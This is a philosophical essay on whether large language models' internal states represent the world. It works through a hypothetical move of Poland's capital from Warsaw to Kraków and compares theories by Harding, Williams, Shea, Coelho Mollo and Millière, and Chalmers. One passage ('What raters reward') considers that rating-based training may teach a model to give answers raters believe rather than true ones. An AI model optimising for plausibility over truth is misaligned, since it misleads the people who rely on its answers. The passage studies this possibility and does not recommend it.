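Theories based on use need a task at which the model can succeed or fail. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models. A pattern of activity must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can test for use by intervening on the pattern. Williams notes that Harding lets the investigator stipulate the task.

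An investigator who chooses naming capitals as the task could therefore find that the model's state represents the capital, and that its answer is wrong after the move. Another who chooses predicting text could find that the same state represents usage, and that the answer is still right. Letting investigators choose the task is sensible for an engineer who wants to know how a model answers geography questions, but it is a poor basis for objective content, because the two investigators' disagreement about content would come only from their choice of task.

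*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises a different objection, that criteria tied to a task make claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. For example, a model might use one state for Warsaw to answer a quiz, translate a timetable and plan a holiday. It would be odd to have to establish a separate representation for each task.

Williams wants a standard that nobody has to stipulate, and he bases it on Shea's view that a system's tasks are the outcomes that selection or learning has stabilised. To identify a language model's tasks, he looks at its training.

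Most language models begin with pre-training, in which they predict the next token of existing documents. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p. Suppose that 98 of every 100 sentences about Poland's capital name Warsaw and the other two mistakenly name Kraków. A model that gives Warsaw 99.9 per cent and Kraków 0.1 per cent has an average loss of about 0.139, while one that gives them 98 and 2 per cent has an average loss of about 0.098. Pre-training would therefore lower the probability that the first model gives to Warsaw, even though Warsaw is correct. In Williams's view, a model with only this training has the task of producing likely text, so "Warsaw" would still count as a success if Poland moved its capital.

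Developers then train many models further using human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the language model. Developers may ask the raters to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams argues that training can now penalize an answer for being false, and not just for being unusual. If so, truth has helped to shape what the model does, and giving true answers can become one of its tasks. The answer "Warsaw" would then become a mistake if Poland moved its capital to Kraków.

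Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from the ultimate functions this serves, such as describing the world correctly. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires an internal state to have suitable causal and informational links with the world, and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

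The two arguments give similarity different roles. Coelho Mollo and Millière think structural correspondence can contribute to grounding but isn't enough for it. A single state that carries information about Warsaw could meet their two conditions. Williams asks whether the match between a whole structure of states and the world explains the model's success. Only his argument would show that similarity itself helps give the model's states their content.

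The table compares what each account implies about the original case. The entries on ratings and next-token training follow Williams's argument, and the others are inferences from the accounts.

| Account | What the state represents | Is "Warsaw" wrong after the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | Everything with a matching structure | No |
| Isaac's causal restriction | The capital, or the usage that reports it | Out of date, but wrong only if the target is Poland today |
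| Harding's criteria | Depends on the stipulated task | Depends on the stipulated task |
| Use, with next-token training only | Usage, or the capital as a means of predicting usage | The answer is a success |
| Use, with training on ratings | The capital, if the model relies on a match with real capitals | Yes, if the ratings made truth part of the task |

### What raters reward

The last row depends on what the ratings reward. If the developers retrain the model after the move, using raters who have not heard about it, the raters will prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków", and training will strengthen a false answer.

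This is a difficult case for Williams. Shea's frogs got no nourishment from pellets, but a model gets as much reward for a false answer that convinces a rater as for a true one. By Shea's reasoning, the model's task might be to give answers that raters believe, in which case "Warsaw" would still count as a success.

Williams could reply that the raters' beliefs have causes too. They think Warsaw is the capital because for most of their lives it was, and they learned this at school or looked it up. On questions like this, the raters approved of the answer because it was true, and their approval is only the means by which truth affected training. That seems right for capitals, but it is less convincing when raters can't check an answer and go by its confident tone. A model could therefore have truth as its standard on some subjects and plausibility on others.

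The raters may never have seen an answer about Poland, so the link between Poland and Warsaw might have persisted through further training simply because nothing in the training affected it. This is another gap in the argument, since Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states which help a model give true answers persist because of the information they carry.

Shared structure could help here. Suppose the model finds many countries' capitals by one shared step, such as adding the vector that Merullo and colleagues found. If raters had marked down false answers about China and Peru, training could have preserved or improved a mechanism that also handles Poland. The mechanism's function would then extend to Poland, as the honeybee dance's function extends to new angles. Nobody has shown that training on ratings selected this mechanism, and Merullo and colleagues studied a model that had only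 been pre-trained. But the possibility gives proponents of historical theories a reason to consider structure.

### Representing the world in order to predict text

Even if a pretrained model's only task is to produce likely text, it might represent real capital cities as a step towards doing so, as in Williams's example of imitating a writer who is bad at geography. So the task of the whole system doesn't settle what each of its internal states represents.

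Chen and colleagues measured success by checking their models' answers against real geography. Williams argues that, because the models had only been pre-trained, the experimenters should have measured whether the answers were probable as text. An intervention that changed a model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra" could improve its geography and make its predictions worse.

Board games provide the best evidence that a network can represent the world as a means to prediction. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on records of Othello moves. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white piece in place of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

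Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network like this acquires the ultimate function of following the rules of the game, because that is the most efficient way to predict the next move. They are more tentative about this than about human ratings. The argument applies only partly to capitals. The positions of the pieces determine which moves are legal, so a network that loses track of the board will predict moves badly, but Poland's capital affects the next word of a document only if the writer knows what it is.

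Suppose a pretrained model has a state whose content is that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. After the capital moves, the state is false but still leads to the right prediction. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with Shea that misrepresentation should explain failure. If false states about capitals always worked as well as true ones, the facts about capitals would explain nothing about the model's success, and it would be better to say that the states represent usage.

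The state is more plausibly about the capital if its being false sometimes leads to bad predictions. For example, the model might predict the wrong word when continuing an article by a geographer who knows about the move and writes "Kraków". The more of the training text came from people who knew the facts, the more a state that matched the facts would have helped the model predict it. The dispute is therefore partly about who wrote the text.

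### Images, robots and search tools

A model trained on photographs has a shorter causal route to Warsaw than a text-only model, since light from the city's buildings produced some of its training data. On a causal account like Isaac's, this should strengthen the case that the model represents the city. But photographs provide little information about which city is the capital. If the government moved the capital by law, the streets would look much the same the next day, and people would learn of the change mainly from words.

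Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have content about the world. They discuss OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. If a picture of Kraków is captioned "Warsaw", CLIP's training rewards it for matching them. They see no obvious source of a function that concerns the world beyond the pictures and captions.

They say the same about bodies. In a system called SayCan, a language model divides an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a robot carries out. The model never learned from the robot's successes or failures, so the robot's contact with apples doesn't give the model's states a new function. By contrast, they have little doubt about an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room. It learned that an unfamiliar object was "a dax" and received a reward for picking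 up the right object when told to fetch one. It could succeed only if its states tracked objects, at least virtual ones.

In a more recent post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these models on images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training preserves some internal states because those states help the robot bring about particular results in the world.

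That depends on how the model is trained. If it only learns to reproduce recorded movements, it is judged by how well it matches the record, much as a language model in pre-training is judged by how well it matches a document. If it tries to pick up a cup and learns from dropping it, the cup itself affects what it learns. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts next-token prediction on varied data, which may implicitly teach a model how actions and events unfold, with further training through interaction, which can teach this explicitly. On a historical theory, training through interaction makes a stronger case for content about the world.

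In the Kraków case, a model with access to the web could find the government's notice and answer "Kraków", even though its weights still linked Poland with Warsaw. It would be misleading to ask what "the model" represented, because the temporary activity produced by the notice would match the new facts and the weights would not. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content in such a system is the original model, a planning component, or the whole process of using tools over time. They suggest that different components may get their content from different histories.

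They also warn that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts. The state that produces the answer "Warsaw" might represent something like the city that matters most in documents about Polish government, rather than a capital or a likely word. For many years, that concept would have given the same answers as the concept of a capital.

### Representing Warsaw and believing something about it

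A model could represent Warsaw without believing anything about it. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions (which can be true or false) and attitudes towards propositions, such as belief. If a model's states for Warsaw, Poland and "capital" are all active, the model might be representing that Warsaw is Poland's capital or that it isn't. If the model represents that Kraków is the capital, this might be a belief, a goal or a supposition made for a story. Finding a map of cities in a model's activations doesn't show which propositions the model represents or what attitudes it has towards them.

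Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from those that a system has only as a disposition. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, active judgements would be in the activations and lasting beliefs in the weights. A model's belief about Poland would then be in its weights even while it was translating a recipe.

Experiments that edit a model's apparent beliefs give mixed results. Researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its output then included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers notes that the edited model did not complete a sentence about a tower in Rome with "the Eiffel Tower". He adds that such methods seem more sensitive to words than to concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. A similar edit could test whether a state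 represents Warsaw. If it does, an edit that makes Kraków the capital should also affect answers about "Warszawa" and "Varsovie", the city's Polish and French names. If only the English answers change, the state is probably tied to the English word.

Whether a model has beliefs also depends on what beliefs are. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories which define belief by a system's dispositions, or by how well beliefs explain its behaviour, imply that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs. Other theories also require conscious experience. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the attitudes needed to mean anything. Someone who accepts this could still hold that a model's internal state represents Warsaw, because a state in the visual cortex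 can represent an edge without anyone intending it to. But they could not accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's further claim that such states make the model's outputs meaningful.

Chalmers proposes to avoid part of this dispute with generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. A language model could likewise have a generalised belief about Poland, whether or not it has conscious experience.

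He thinks it is hard to say whether a language model's attitudes are about words or the world, but believes that models can at least represent the world's structure. He also mentions a middle course for cases where the connection with the environment is uncertain. Instead of attributing thoughts about water, an interpreter can use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". For Warsaw, the description might be "the city that people call 'Warsaw'", which is about a city but identifies it through a word. Many people know little more than this about a distant capital.

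Chalmers suggests that a model which consistently gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that still answered "Warsaw" however people phrased the question would seem to have one. But this assumes that the model's attitude is about Poland's capital. If the attitude is about what people usually write, the model's belief would still be true.
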